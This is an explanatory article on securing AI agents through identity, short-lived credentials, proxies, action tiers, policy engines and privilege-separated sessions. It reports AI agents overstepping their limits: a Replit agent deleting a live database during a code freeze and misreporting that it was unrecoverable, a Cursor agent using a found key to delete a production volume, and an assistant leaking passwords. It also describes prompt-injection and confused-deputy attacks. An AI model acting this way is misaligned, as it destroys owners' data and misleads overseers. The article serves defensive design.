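The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it use the login of the person who launched it. The agent then gets all of that person's access. Suppose a support supervisor lends her login to an agent that sorts tickets. The agent only needs to read the queue and change labels, but her login also lets it issue refunds and export the customer list. A hidden instruction in one ticket could make the agent do either.

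FedScoop's opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that a log may show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or an agent opened it. Afterwards, the supervisor could not prove from the logs that she didn't issue a refund, and investigators could not search for the agent's other actions by name. The company also could not shut the agent out without locking out the supervisor.

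Employees can work around the restricted connections a company gives its agents. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a company whose official connection appeared to keep an AI assistant out of internal documentation. An employee asked the assistant whether a new access token would get it in, and the token worked. Companies can restrict who may create such tokens, but employees have less reason to look for a workaround if there is an approved way to get the documents.

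### Three choices of identity

A company can give the agent the person's identity, an identity of its own, or its own with the person's attached:

| Identity | What the agent can do | What the logs show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's | Everything the person can do | The person only | One hijacking exposes all of the person's access |
| The agent's own | Whatever the company allows that agent | The agent only | A user with few rights can get the agent to use its wider ones |
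| The agent's own, with the person's attached | Only what both the agent and the person may do | Both names | Every service has to check two identities |

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out the first choice in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He decides between the other two by asking whether the agent does a job for the business or a task for one person.

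The ticket-sorting agent handles every customer's tickets and works for the business rather than a particular employee, so Thakker would give it its own identity, with permission to read the queue and to change only routing and labels. The company should still record who is responsible for what the agent does, including at night.

**The infrastructure agent**, which changes servers and networks, usually works for one engineer, so it should carry both identities. Its permissions are then the overlap between two sets:

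**allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ person's permissions**

Suppose an agent may propose changes to servers and networks but may not apply them. An engineer may propose and apply network changes but has no rights over servers. When the agent works on her behalf, it can propose network changes. It cannot propose server changes because she lacks permission, and it cannot apply any changes because the agent itself lacks permission.

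This arrangement prevents one kind of confused deputy, in which an employee uses an agent to exceed their own rights, but it does not stop prompt injection. If the engineer asks the agent to read a stranger's message, an instruction hidden in the message can make the agent use any privilege in the overlap. David C's rule would cut the agent's privileges to the stranger's at that point. The harness also has to take the engineer's identity from her login rather than from the model, which could be persuaded to name someone more senior.

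The repair agent works for the business and handles reports from strangers, so it gets its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving every agent a separate identity with its own keys or certificates, and keeping a registry of approved agents. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry. The agencies also advise regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, which would reveal any that a departed employee left behind.

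### The life of a credential

Suppose the repair agent's harness needs the diagnostic records for one bug. A short-lived credential would go through five stages:

1. **Proof.** The harness first has to show which program it is. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, lets it do this without a stored password. An identity service checks facts reported by the operating system or cloud platform, such as which program is asking and where it runs. If these match a registered agent, the service issues a signed identity document that soon expires.
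2. **Issue.** The harness presents the document to a token service and asks to read the records for that bug. The token service checks the company's policy, then issues a ten-minute token that names the agent, the customer-data service and that one action.
3. **Use.** The customer-data service checks the token's signature, intended recipient, expiry time and permitted action on every request, and logs the agent's name.
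4. **Expiry.** After ten minutes the service rejects the token, and the harness has to ask for another.
5. **Revocation.** If the company suspects a hijacking, it removes the agent from the registry, and the token service stops issuing tokens to it. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept an existing token until it expires. For dangerous actions, the service should also ask the token service whether the token is still valid.

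At the second stage, the infrastructure agent's token also has to name the engineer. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting one program limited access to another, has a procedure for this called token exchange. The harness exchanges the engineer's token and the agent's for a new token that names both. The company still has to write the policy that works out the overlap between their permissions.

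Thakker warns against keeping a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new tokens, in the same environment as a short-lived access token. A thief who copied both could keep renewing access, so the refresh token is another long-lived secret.

### A 90-day key and a 10-minute token

How much a short lifetime protects a key depends on how quickly thieves use it. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who hid decoy keys in software packages on public sites. In the first round, they published 100 packages containing keys for Amazon's cloud. Half the keys were used within 51 seconds, 93% within five minutes, and all within 15 minutes.

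Thieves treated keys for AI models differently. They tested OpenAI keys soon after publication, then mostly left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last package was published, someone emptied one account in less than a day. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that thieves resell working keys, which sit idle until a buyer uses them.

If a theft is equally likely at any point in a credential's life, these are the chances that the credential still works when the thief first tries it:

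| Time from theft to first use | 90-day key | 10-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| 51 seconds | Over 99.9% | 91.5% |
| 5 minutes | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 15 minutes | Over 99.9% | 0% |
| 30 days | 67% | 0% |

A ten-minute limit would therefore stop a thief who waits, but only about one in twelve of those who act after 51 seconds. Its main benefit against fast thieves is that it leaves them at most nine minutes, while someone with a stolen 90-day key has 45 days on average.

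If the token could read all 40,000 customer records, a thief's script could copy them in nine minutes at about 73 a second. If it could read only the 5 records that the session allows, the loss would be $500 however fast the script ran. Narrow permissions may also discourage theft. In a later round of the experiment, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys to run a model.

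Companies can also tie a token to the program that requested it. A standard called DPoP does this by having the program sign each request with a private key that it never sends. Someone who copies only the token cannot use it elsewhere, but an attacker who hijacks the program and runs code inside it could still use both the token and the key.

Short-lived credentials also make it easier to clean up after a breach. Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* reports that an attacker stole more than 50,000 credentials between 9 and 19 November 2026 by exploiting a software flaw whose fix had been available for almost a year. Even after the fix is installed, stolen credentials work until they expire or their owners revoke them. Ten-minute tokens would have expired before most owners heard of the theft.

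The drawback is that every agent depends on the token service. If the service fails, the repair agent has to stop within ten minutes, whereas an agent with a 90-day key could keep working. Stopping is the safer failure, but a company that relies on its agents will need a backup token service.

Even temporary credentials are better kept out of the sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes how two flaws in an Amazon toolkit for agents could expose the temporary credentials attached to a sandbox. The flaws didn't break the microVM isolation, and the possible damage depended on what the credentials permitted. BeyondTrust, the security company that reported the flaws, noted that misuse could look like ordinary activity in Amazon's logs. Amazon has fixed both flaws, and BeyondTrust recommends attaching no credentials when the code doesn't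 need Amazon's services.

### How a credential proxy works

A credential proxy is a service outside the sandbox that attaches a key to approved requests, so that the agent never holds the key. For some older services that accept only permanent keys, Thakker considers a proxy the only way to keep the key away from the agent. A request from code in a sandbox goes through these steps:

1. The code sends the request with a harmless placeholder where the key would go.
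2. The sandbox's only outbound route takes the request to the proxy.
3. The proxy identifies the agent from the connection itself, since hostile code could write any name in the request.
4. It checks the destination and the action against that agent's permissions, and refuses anything not on the list.
5. It obtains a short-lived token for that one request, or takes the permanent key from a secure store, and puts it in place of the placeholder.
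6. It encrypts the request, sends it to the approved destination, and logs the agent, the destination and which credential it attached.

The proxy should also remove the credential from any reply in which the service repeats it, so that the credential doesn't reach the sandbox.

A proxy hides the key, but a hijacked agent can still use the key's authority by sending requests through the proxy. If the repair agent's proxy approved every query and attached a key with access to the whole customer table, a hijacking could still cost $4 million. The proxy would help only by limiting the attacker to queries made through the agent during the session.

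A proxy also concentrates many agents' authority in one place, so its mistakes can be expensive. It can go wrong in several ways:

A proxy that attaches a key to a request without checking that the destination is approved can send the key to an attacker. The proxy has to check every request, because a destination can change after someone approves it.

If agents share a key, the receiving service cannot tell them apart in its logs. The key also needs enough access for all of them, so each agent gets more than its own job requires. Revoking the key stops them all. Giving each agent a separate credential solves these problems.

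If the repair agent sends its token to a search service, which passes it to the customer database, anyone who compromises the search service can use the token to impersonate the agent. The search service should instead exchange the token for one that only the database accepts and that permits only the current query. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that each delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

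Thakker notes that a key store on the agent's own machine only moves the secret. Code that escaped the sandbox could reach the store, so the proxy and its keys should be on another machine when the agent runs untrusted code.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Docker Sandboxes uses a proxy on the host to keep real keys out of its microVMs. In late 2026, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that the proxy did not properly check where it sent those keys. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), when a developer approved an add-on, Docker recorded which sites could receive the key, but did not check the destination again in later sessions. A change to the add-on could therefore send the key somewhere the developer had never approved, even though the microVM was still secure.

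The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. According to PCQuest, it was present from version 0.43.0 until 0.55.0, which Docker released on 30 November. Docker's release notes (Docker, 2026) date version 0.54.1 to 24 November, so a developer could have updated six days before the fix and still been exposed. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

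In version 0.55.0, the proxy sends a credential only to the destinations approved for it. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, adds that the proxy now treats a credential with no approved destination as missing, so it fails closed. Docker had made a similar change on 3 November for user-defined secrets, which stopped working unless the user named a destination.

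SC Media advises users to upgrade, review their earlier approvals, and replace their keys if they notice suspicious activity. Waiting for suspicious activity may be too lenient, because the logs recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had attached a key, so a theft would have looked like normal traffic. Replacing every key that a third-party add-on could use during those months is little trouble compared with a theft.

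### The exposed password file

The coding assistant in TechRadar's other case had no proxy. An engineer asked it to review proposed code changes, and the project's instructions were to get a GitLab access token from a settings file. The file also held production passwords and credentials for the company's human resources and business intelligence systems. The assistant read the whole file in each of 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service.

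When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant instead read all of the computer's environment variables, which are shared program settings that often include keys. This exposed more passwords. The assistant eventually acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. NordLayer, whose monitoring product observed the sessions, reported the incident but did not establish that anyone misused the passwords.

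No attacker was involved, so a defence against prompt injection would not have helped. The assistant needed one token, and nothing separated that token from the production passwords. A proxy could have attached the GitLab token without showing it to the model, and the company could have kept the settings file and the environment variables out of the sandbox. Thakker's sample policy for coding agents bans credentials from the agent's environment and blocks files that usually contain them, even in the project folder.

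After such a leak, the company has to replace every credential in the file, because it no longer controls all the copies. Telling the assistant to be more careful would be a weak fix. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika says agents do not retain a company's rules between sessions and sometimes break explicit instructions within a single session.

### What NIST has proposed

In February 2026, a cybersecurity centre run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The centre, which builds working demonstrations of security standards, proposed a project to show how organisations can deploy agents securely with identity standards they already know, and asked for comments.

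According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said the centre normally starts such work when standards are more mature. More of the roughly 650 responses favoured adapting existing standards than devising new ones.

Fisher's *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026) opened a series of NIST posts on the subject. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes the post's warning that shared credentials, static tokens and overly broad access would bring back weaknesses that identity specialists have spent decades trying to remove. The post also covers agents that run under a user's own account on a laptop, according to @IT's Japanese article *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. NIST does not expect that practice to end, so it suggests strict sandboxes to limit what those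 agents can reach. The post also gives the example of a "flight plan", which sets out in advance what the agent may do, to avoid wearing people out with approval requests.

In September, the centre outlined a demonstration of how to identify and authorise agents in software development. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), set out ten principles on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Software separate from the agent's reasoning should decide what the agent may do, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

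These principles closely match the advice from Thakker and the Australian Signals Directorate, but they are not yet a tested design. The centre plans more demonstrations for companies and consumers, and then a detailed practice guide. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, so a company should ask any vendor that claims to meet all ten how it fills the gaps.

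## Bounding what the agent can change in production

An agent with its own identity and a token that expires after ten minutes can still delete a live database if its permissions allow it. This can happen without an attacker, as it did at two companies in 2025 and 2026.

### Two databases deleted by mistake

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent not to change any code without his permission (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database*, 2025). The agent deleted his live database anyway, during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, 2025). The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent still had permission to write to the live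 database.

Lemkin seems to have believed the agent's message that nothing could reverse the deletion. But The Stack notes that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that covers database changes, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data. After an agent makes a mistake, its account of the damage may also be wrong, so people should rely on the platform's documentation and a restore procedure they have already tried.

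The second case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, a start-up whose software runs car rental businesses. It was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, an error should have affected only staging, the test copy of the service. But the agent found a key on the developer's machine for Railway, the company that hosted the database, and used it to delete the production storage volume. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent treated it as a step towards fixing something unrelated.

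The key had account-wide access, the broadest of the four levels Railway offers. A key limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume. Railway kept volumes for 48 hours if they were deleted through its dashboard, but erased them at once if they were deleted through its API, the interface that programs use. Railway's staff had explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April.

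The backups were on the same volume as the live data. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. His company began rebuilding records by hand, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS's supplier, Railway, then recovered all the data. Railway says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that it keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. PocketOS therefore depended on Railway's staff to recover data it could not reach itself.

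Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. Crane blamed Railway's design more than the model, while Railway stressed the broad key, but their accounts agree on the missing controls: a narrower key, which would have prevented the deletion, and a delay or separate backups, either of which would have made recovery routine.

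### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

A company can decide how tightly to control each action by asking whether it could undo the action and how many customers or systems the action would affect. This gives four tiers:

| Tier | Example for the repair agent | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open a bug report or a copy of the code | Automatic, within the record caps |
| Propose | Submit a fix for review, or preview a release | Automatic, because nothing changes until someone else applies it |
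| Reversible change | Release a reviewed fix | Staged release, automatic rollback, and limits on rate and amount |
| Irreversible change | Delete a database, or email every customer | No permission for the agent; a person does it, with a delay where possible |

The tier depends on the system as well as the action. At Railway, deleting a volume was reversible from the dashboard but irreversible through the API, so a company that assigned tiers based on the dashboard would have put API deletion in the wrong one. A combination of small changes can also belong in a higher tier than each change alone. Restarting one server is easy to undo, but restarting all of them at once takes the service down, and the lost service time can't be restored to customers.

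Podala Narasimha's scheme for agents that manage servers also varies the control by environment. Reads and proposals run automatically everywhere. Direct changes run automatically in development, trigger a notification in staging, and need approval in production. Deletions need approval even in development, and the production system refuses them. Requiring approval for deletions in development is sensible because an agent can mistake production for a test copy.

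### Separating proposals from changes

The agent that writes a change should not have permission to apply it. The repair agent can submit a fix to the review pipeline that the company's engineers use, where automated tests run and an engineer reads the code. A separate program, with its own identity, releases the fix after the engineer accepts it. The agent then has no production credential for an attacker to use, and the pipeline keeps a history of changes that the company can reverse.

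The same arrangement works for servers and networks. The company keeps a description of its intended configuration in a code repository, and a program adjusts the live systems to match the version reviewers have accepted. An agent can propose an edit to the description without access to the systems.

A dry run makes such a proposal easier to judge, because it calculates the effects of a change without making it. Railway's dashboard similarly collects changes to a project and shows the differences before the user deploys them. For the repair agent, a useful dry run would report that a release replaces two files and alters no database tables. If it reported that the release would delete a table, the reviewer would know to stop. The live system may change between the dry run and the release, so the release program should repeat the calculation and stop if the result differs.

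Review does not catch everything. Podala Narasimha warns that an agent under an attacker's influence can submit a subtly harmful fix, and that only the quality of the review protects the company. Some fixes will also contain unintentional mistakes that look correct.

### Containing a bad change

A staged release limits the damage from a mistake that passes review. Suppose the company bundles accepted fixes into hourly releases. Each release goes to 1% of customers for 30 minutes, then to 10% for 30 minutes, and then to everyone. Monitoring software compares error rates between customers with and without the new version, and restores the old version if errors rise.

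By the earlier estimate, a full outage costs $50,000 an hour. If losses are proportional to the number of customers affected, a fault that the monitor detects ten minutes into the first stage costs about $83. If the monitor misses the fault in both early stages and detects it ten minutes after the full release, the loss is $250 in the first stage, $2,500 in the second and $8,333 after the full release, or about $11,100 in total. The earlier estimate for an eight-hour outage was $400,000. The repair agent's hijackings and mistakes together caused an expected 3.6 such outages a year, so at $11,100 each, the yearly loss would fall from $1.44 million to about $40,000.

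This calculation covers only faults that the monitor can detect and the company can reverse. The monitor would miss a fix that copies customer data without raising errors. Restoring the old program does not recover records that the new version has overwritten, so the company should release changes to stored data separately and back up the data first. The agent must have no control over the monitor, its thresholds or the rollback.

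Limits on the rate and amount of change keep an agent from repeating a harmful action indefinitely. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that worsens an incident by repeatedly restarting a program when the fault is in a database elsewhere. He considers such runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they need no adversary. He proposes a limit on the number of changes per period and a circuit breaker that stops the agent and calls a person after repeated failed repairs to the same object, repeated refusals, or a change that did not improve the original problem. The service that applies the changes should keep the count, since the agent could reset a per-session count by starting a new session.

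Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, but the delay has to be longer than the longest period when nobody is checking. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and an engineer first checks at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed, so a 48-hour delay would have been too short. Customers would report a missing live database within minutes, but a missing archive might go unnoticed for weeks. Each deletion should therefore alert someone, and the agent should not have permission to shorten the delay or permanently remove deleted items.

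Backups remain useful after the delay has passed if the agent cannot reach them. They belong in a separate account whose keys do not work in production, and the program that writes them should have permission to add copies but not to delete or replace them. The company should practise restoring them, which also shows how many hours of work it would lose. An untested backup may be incomplete or, as at PocketOS, three months old.

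### Checking each tool call

A permission decision made at the start of a task can be wrong ten steps later. By then, the repair agent may have read a stranger's text, used up its allowance of customer records, or released a fix. An engineer may have announced a code freeze or withdrawn the agent's access. A service that stores its first decision and reuses it misses these changes, which was part of the problem in the Australian Signals Directorate's example of the compromised scheduling component. The harness should request a new decision before each call, based on the call's exact arguments and the task's current state.

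For the repair agent, the policy could be as short as this:

```
Check every call when the agent makes it. Apply NEVER rules first.

NEVER   delete or overwrite a database, volume, backup or log
NEVER   change permissions, build scripts, rollback settings
        or this policy
ALLOW   read the assigned bug report and a copy of the code
ALLOW   read diagnostic records for this bug, up to 5 per session
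ALLOW   run tests in this session's microVM
ALLOW   submit one proposed fix for review
ASK     add a fix to the next hourly release: an engineer must
        approve this exact version; at most 5 fixes per release

REFUSE  everything else, and everything if this check fails to run
```

Software can enforce a limit on an agent only if the limit applies to a specific tool whose arguments the software can compare with approved values. For example, "add a fix to the next hourly release" would be one tool that takes a version number, and the policy service would look up that number in the list of approved versions. A limit such as "make only sensible changes" would leave the decision to a model.

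### Progent and changing policies

The repair agent does the same kind of job every time, so one policy can cover all its tasks. A general assistant needs different permissions for each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives each task its own policy.

Each Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. It then sends the agent an explanation so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

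A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text arrives. In one example, the user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, but the policy includes no tool for sending email.

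An attacker's text could persuade the model to add one. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one in ordinary software. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

so that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. To make the comparison, an SMT solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once) looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block.

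Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These results assume a careless approver who accepts every policy expansion. When the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%, and when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, it was zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read.

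Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules based on prior knowledge of which tools to trust stopped all of them. A company whose agent does a narrow, repetitive job should probably write the rules itself and keep them fixed.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises three objections to Progent: people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, it does not cover attacks on an agent's text output, and its policy updates may loosen the rules when a tool returns hostile text. The comparison of old and new policies addresses the last objection only if the approver is willing to reject an update. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the tool calls the task needs, such as persuading a shopping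 agent to prefer one seller's product.

### Mandatory access control

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) describes SEAgent as a mandatory access control framework, which means central rules apply whatever an individual agent attempts. SEAgent bases its decisions on where information came from.

In SEAgent, an administrator labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. Other agents and document stores get simpler labels. As the agents work, SEAgent records in a graph how information passes between users, agents, tools and stores. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for a path that matches a rule. One rule denies any write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity that follows from unfiltered outside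 content, even if the content passed through several agents. Another denies any tool call above low sensitivity that traces back to an unverified agent, even through a trusted one. This second rule stops a confused deputy attack in which an untrusted search agent sends a trusted smart-lock agent a request to open the front door.

On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.14% to zero. With IsolateGPT, a competing system that isolates tools from one another, the rate was 0.82%. SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the ordinary tasks that used one or two tools, and 5.13% of those that used three or more. Its rule checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. SEAgent's attack success rate depends on correct labels for each benchmark's tools, which a language model proposed and people corrected.

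In both wrongly blocked tasks, an agent read Wikipedia and then recorded health data or booked an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid such blocks. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker's edit could then trigger the same actions. Asking the user in such cases would be safer.

SEAgent has two weaknesses for production work. It allows any call that matches no rule, so a dangerous tool stays available if nobody wrote a rule for it. Its design also assumes that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to. Neither the 2025 deletion nor the 2026 one involved hostile input, so rules triggered by an untrusted source would not have stopped them. Progent's rules could have, since a task in staging gives no reason to allow deleting a production volume.

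However, the PocketOS agent sent its deletion request directly to Railway with the key it had found, so it did not need a tool for deleting volumes. A policy at the tool boundary that permits general shell commands misses such a request, so the live system has to check changes too.

### Admission rules in Kubernetes

The container system Kubernetes can check each requested change before accepting it. Its older role permissions cover only actions and types of object, so they can allow or forbid an agent to change the number of running copies of a program, but they cannot limit which number it chooses. Admission rules examine the content of the request, so they can allow three copies but forbid zero, which would shut the program down.

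Podala Narasimha's sample policy blocks requests from agents' accounts to change the cluster's control systems or the area where the agents run. It also blocks requests to delete a program or reduce it to zero copies, and returns a message directing the agent to propose a deletion for review instead. If Kubernetes cannot evaluate the policy, it rejects the request. Because the check runs in the server that receives every change, an agent cannot avoid it by bypassing the harness.

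The sample is an illustration without measurements, and it has two gaps that matter for a case like PocketOS. It covers two kinds of running program but not storage volumes, so a company would have to add a rule for volumes or withhold from agents the right to delete them. It also recognises agents by account name, so an agent that found an administrator's key would be treated as the administrator. Delayed deletion and separate backups are more dependable here because they apply to everyone, including administrators.

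### Agents that click through web pages

A policy can refuse a tool called "delete project", but an agent that operates a browser has tools such as "click" and "type". A click carries too little information for a policy to check, as in Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL. Blocking particular routes doesn't work well either. In *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent barred from navigating directly to a site reached it through a search engine.

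Their system, CellMate, ignores the clicks and checks the requests that the browser sends to the website as a result. Adding a login key on GitLab, for example, always sends the same type of request to the same address, whatever the agent clicked to get there. CellMate works in four steps:

1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which translates requests into actions such as "view cart" or "place order". They or another trusted party also write a set of possible rules.
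2. A language model reads the user's task and selects the fewest rules it needs. It sees no web pages at this stage, so hidden instructions cannot influence it.
3. The user confirms the selection, including any amounts, such as a spending limit of $50.
4. A browser extension checks every request against those rules until the task ends.

Some rules have to take the agent's earlier actions into account. An agent allowed to check out a cart under $50 could check out two carts at $49 each, so CellMate can also count purchases. CellMate also has to check the current total. If the agent changes a quantity and checks out before the page updates, CellMate may check the old price, so it slows down rapid changes.

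To test CellMate's enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that attempted attacks on GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding an attacker's key, while the rules allowed only reading and writing issues. CellMate blocked all 12. It added 7.25% to page-loading time with 100 sitemap entries and 15% with 300. The scripts all attempted forbidden actions, so the test did not cover harm done through permitted ones, such as posting a comment that contains a secret.

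The three models tested chose the right rules in at least 94% of tasks in each category. Amounts were harder to get right than rules. On 32 shopping tasks that needed an amount, the models got both right in 81% to 97% of cases, so the user's confirmation matters most for spending limits.

The larger obstacle is that websites have to publish sitemaps and keep them up to date. An action missing from the sitemap gets no protection beyond what the browser already provides, and CellMate does not check WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates. Until sitemaps are common, a company can write them for the few internal sites its agent uses. For other sites, a separate account without permission to buy or delete anything is safer.

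### What to ask a person

Human approval is for decisions that cannot be reduced to rules. A policy can forbid scaling a program to zero, but a person has to judge whether restarting the program now is wise. But people are poor at checking a constant stream of requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts.

Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the 93% figure does not prove carelessness. A better measure would be how many harmful requests people approve, which the figure does not show. But a person who approves nearly every request has little reason to expect the next one to be different, and a harmful request looks much like the others. Podala Narasimha lists approval fatigue as a remaining risk in his design but does not measure it.

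One reason to use fewer approval prompts is the time they take. If the repair agent asked for approval ten times per task and an engineer spent 30 seconds on each request, approvals for 24,000 tasks a year would take 2,000 hours and cost $160,000 at $80 an hour. The same time would be enough for one five-minute review of each finished fix, which is more useful because the engineer sees the complete change and the test results.

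Most of the other prompts can be removed without weakening security. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in its own use of Claude Code by 84%, because actions inside the sandbox no longer needed approval. A rule can refuse actions that the company would never approve, so those don't need a prompt either. Prompts are still needed for changes to production that are hard to undo or affect many customers, and that the agent sometimes has a good reason to make. They should also be used for expansions of a policy, as in Progent.

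There are reasons to keep this last group, even though reviews cost $160,000 a year and the repair agent's outages would cost only about $40,000 with staged release in place. A monitor cannot detect a backdoor, and the repair agent writes its fixes after reading strangers' text. Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. Claude Code's auto mode classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, and in Progent's tests human review removed the 1.0% of attacks that still succeeded when software accepted every expansion. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because a reviewer in an experiment is probably more alert than an engineer at the end of a working day.

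Podala Narasimha proposes showing the approver who made the request, the reason for it, the exact arguments, and a dry run of the effects. The approver should give the reason the least weight, because the model wrote it and a hidden instruction may have influenced it. Ordinary software should produce the rest and translate it into terms a person can judge. The request that deleted PocketOS's data identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, from which an approver would have learned almost nothing. A useful prompt would have included the name of the production database, a warning that its backups would also be deleted, and the date of the newest copy stored elsewhere.

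The approval prompt must also reach a person through a channel the agent cannot use. An agent can supply a confirmation as easily as it sends the original request, so adding the confirmation step that Crane complained was missing from Railway's API, as TechSpot notes, would not be enough on its own. Approval should cover one exact call and expire soon afterwards, so that the agent cannot use it for a different action. SEAgent's "always allow this pattern" button creates a permanent exception, which is convenient for reading a calendar but would let one hurried click authorize later changes to production.

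## Arranging the controls when an agent needs all three

The repair agent starts each task by reading a stranger's bug report, and it also runs code, reads customer records and deploys fixes. Meta's Rule of Two does not allow it to do all of this unsupervised in one session. A developer may, however, start a new session with a fresh context window, so the company can split the job into sessions that each lack something an attacker needs.

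*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a principle for setting an agent's limits: once the agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

### Three sessions in place of one

The repair session reads the bug report, writes a fix and runs the tests in a microVM. It has no access to customer records or the live service. The lookup session reads diagnostic records, has no network connection and never receives the bug report. The release session proposes deploying the fix but holds no production credential. A separate program deploys the fix after an engineer approves it.

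Each session needs its own identity and its own working folder, and they must not share memory. Otherwise a hijacked repair session could leave an instruction where another session would read it. Everything that passes between them goes through a checking program, which is ordinary software outside all three:

| Handoff | What may pass | Format | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair to lookup | Error code, software version, hour of the error | Two choices from fixed lists and a whole number | The checking program rejects any other value, and the database applies the record caps |
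| Lookup to repair | Operating system, one setting, number of customers affected | One of six systems, on or off, one of five ranges | The checking program rejects any other value and permits one answer per task |
| Repair to release | The fix's number, type of bug, existing files changed, count of new files, test result | Numbers, choices from fixed lists, and yes or no | The checking program works out the file details from the fix, and the build server reruns the tests |
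| Release to engineer | A proposal for one exact version, with the code attached | A fixed form that software fills in | The engineer reads the code, and the release program confirms that the version matches |

The release session refers to the fix by number and never opens it, because a comment in the code could contain an instruction. The summary gives the number of new files but not their names, because a name could contain one too. The public reply on the bug page comes from a short list of standard messages.

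These formats follow *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025). They let a model that reads untrusted text pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. None of these can express a new instruction. Lists of values are also kept short, because a long series of numbers could spell out a message. In case studies of a shopping agent, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent, these restrictions reduced the attack success rate to zero. Jacob and colleagues built only the parts of each agent that posed a security problem, so the result does not cover a complete product.

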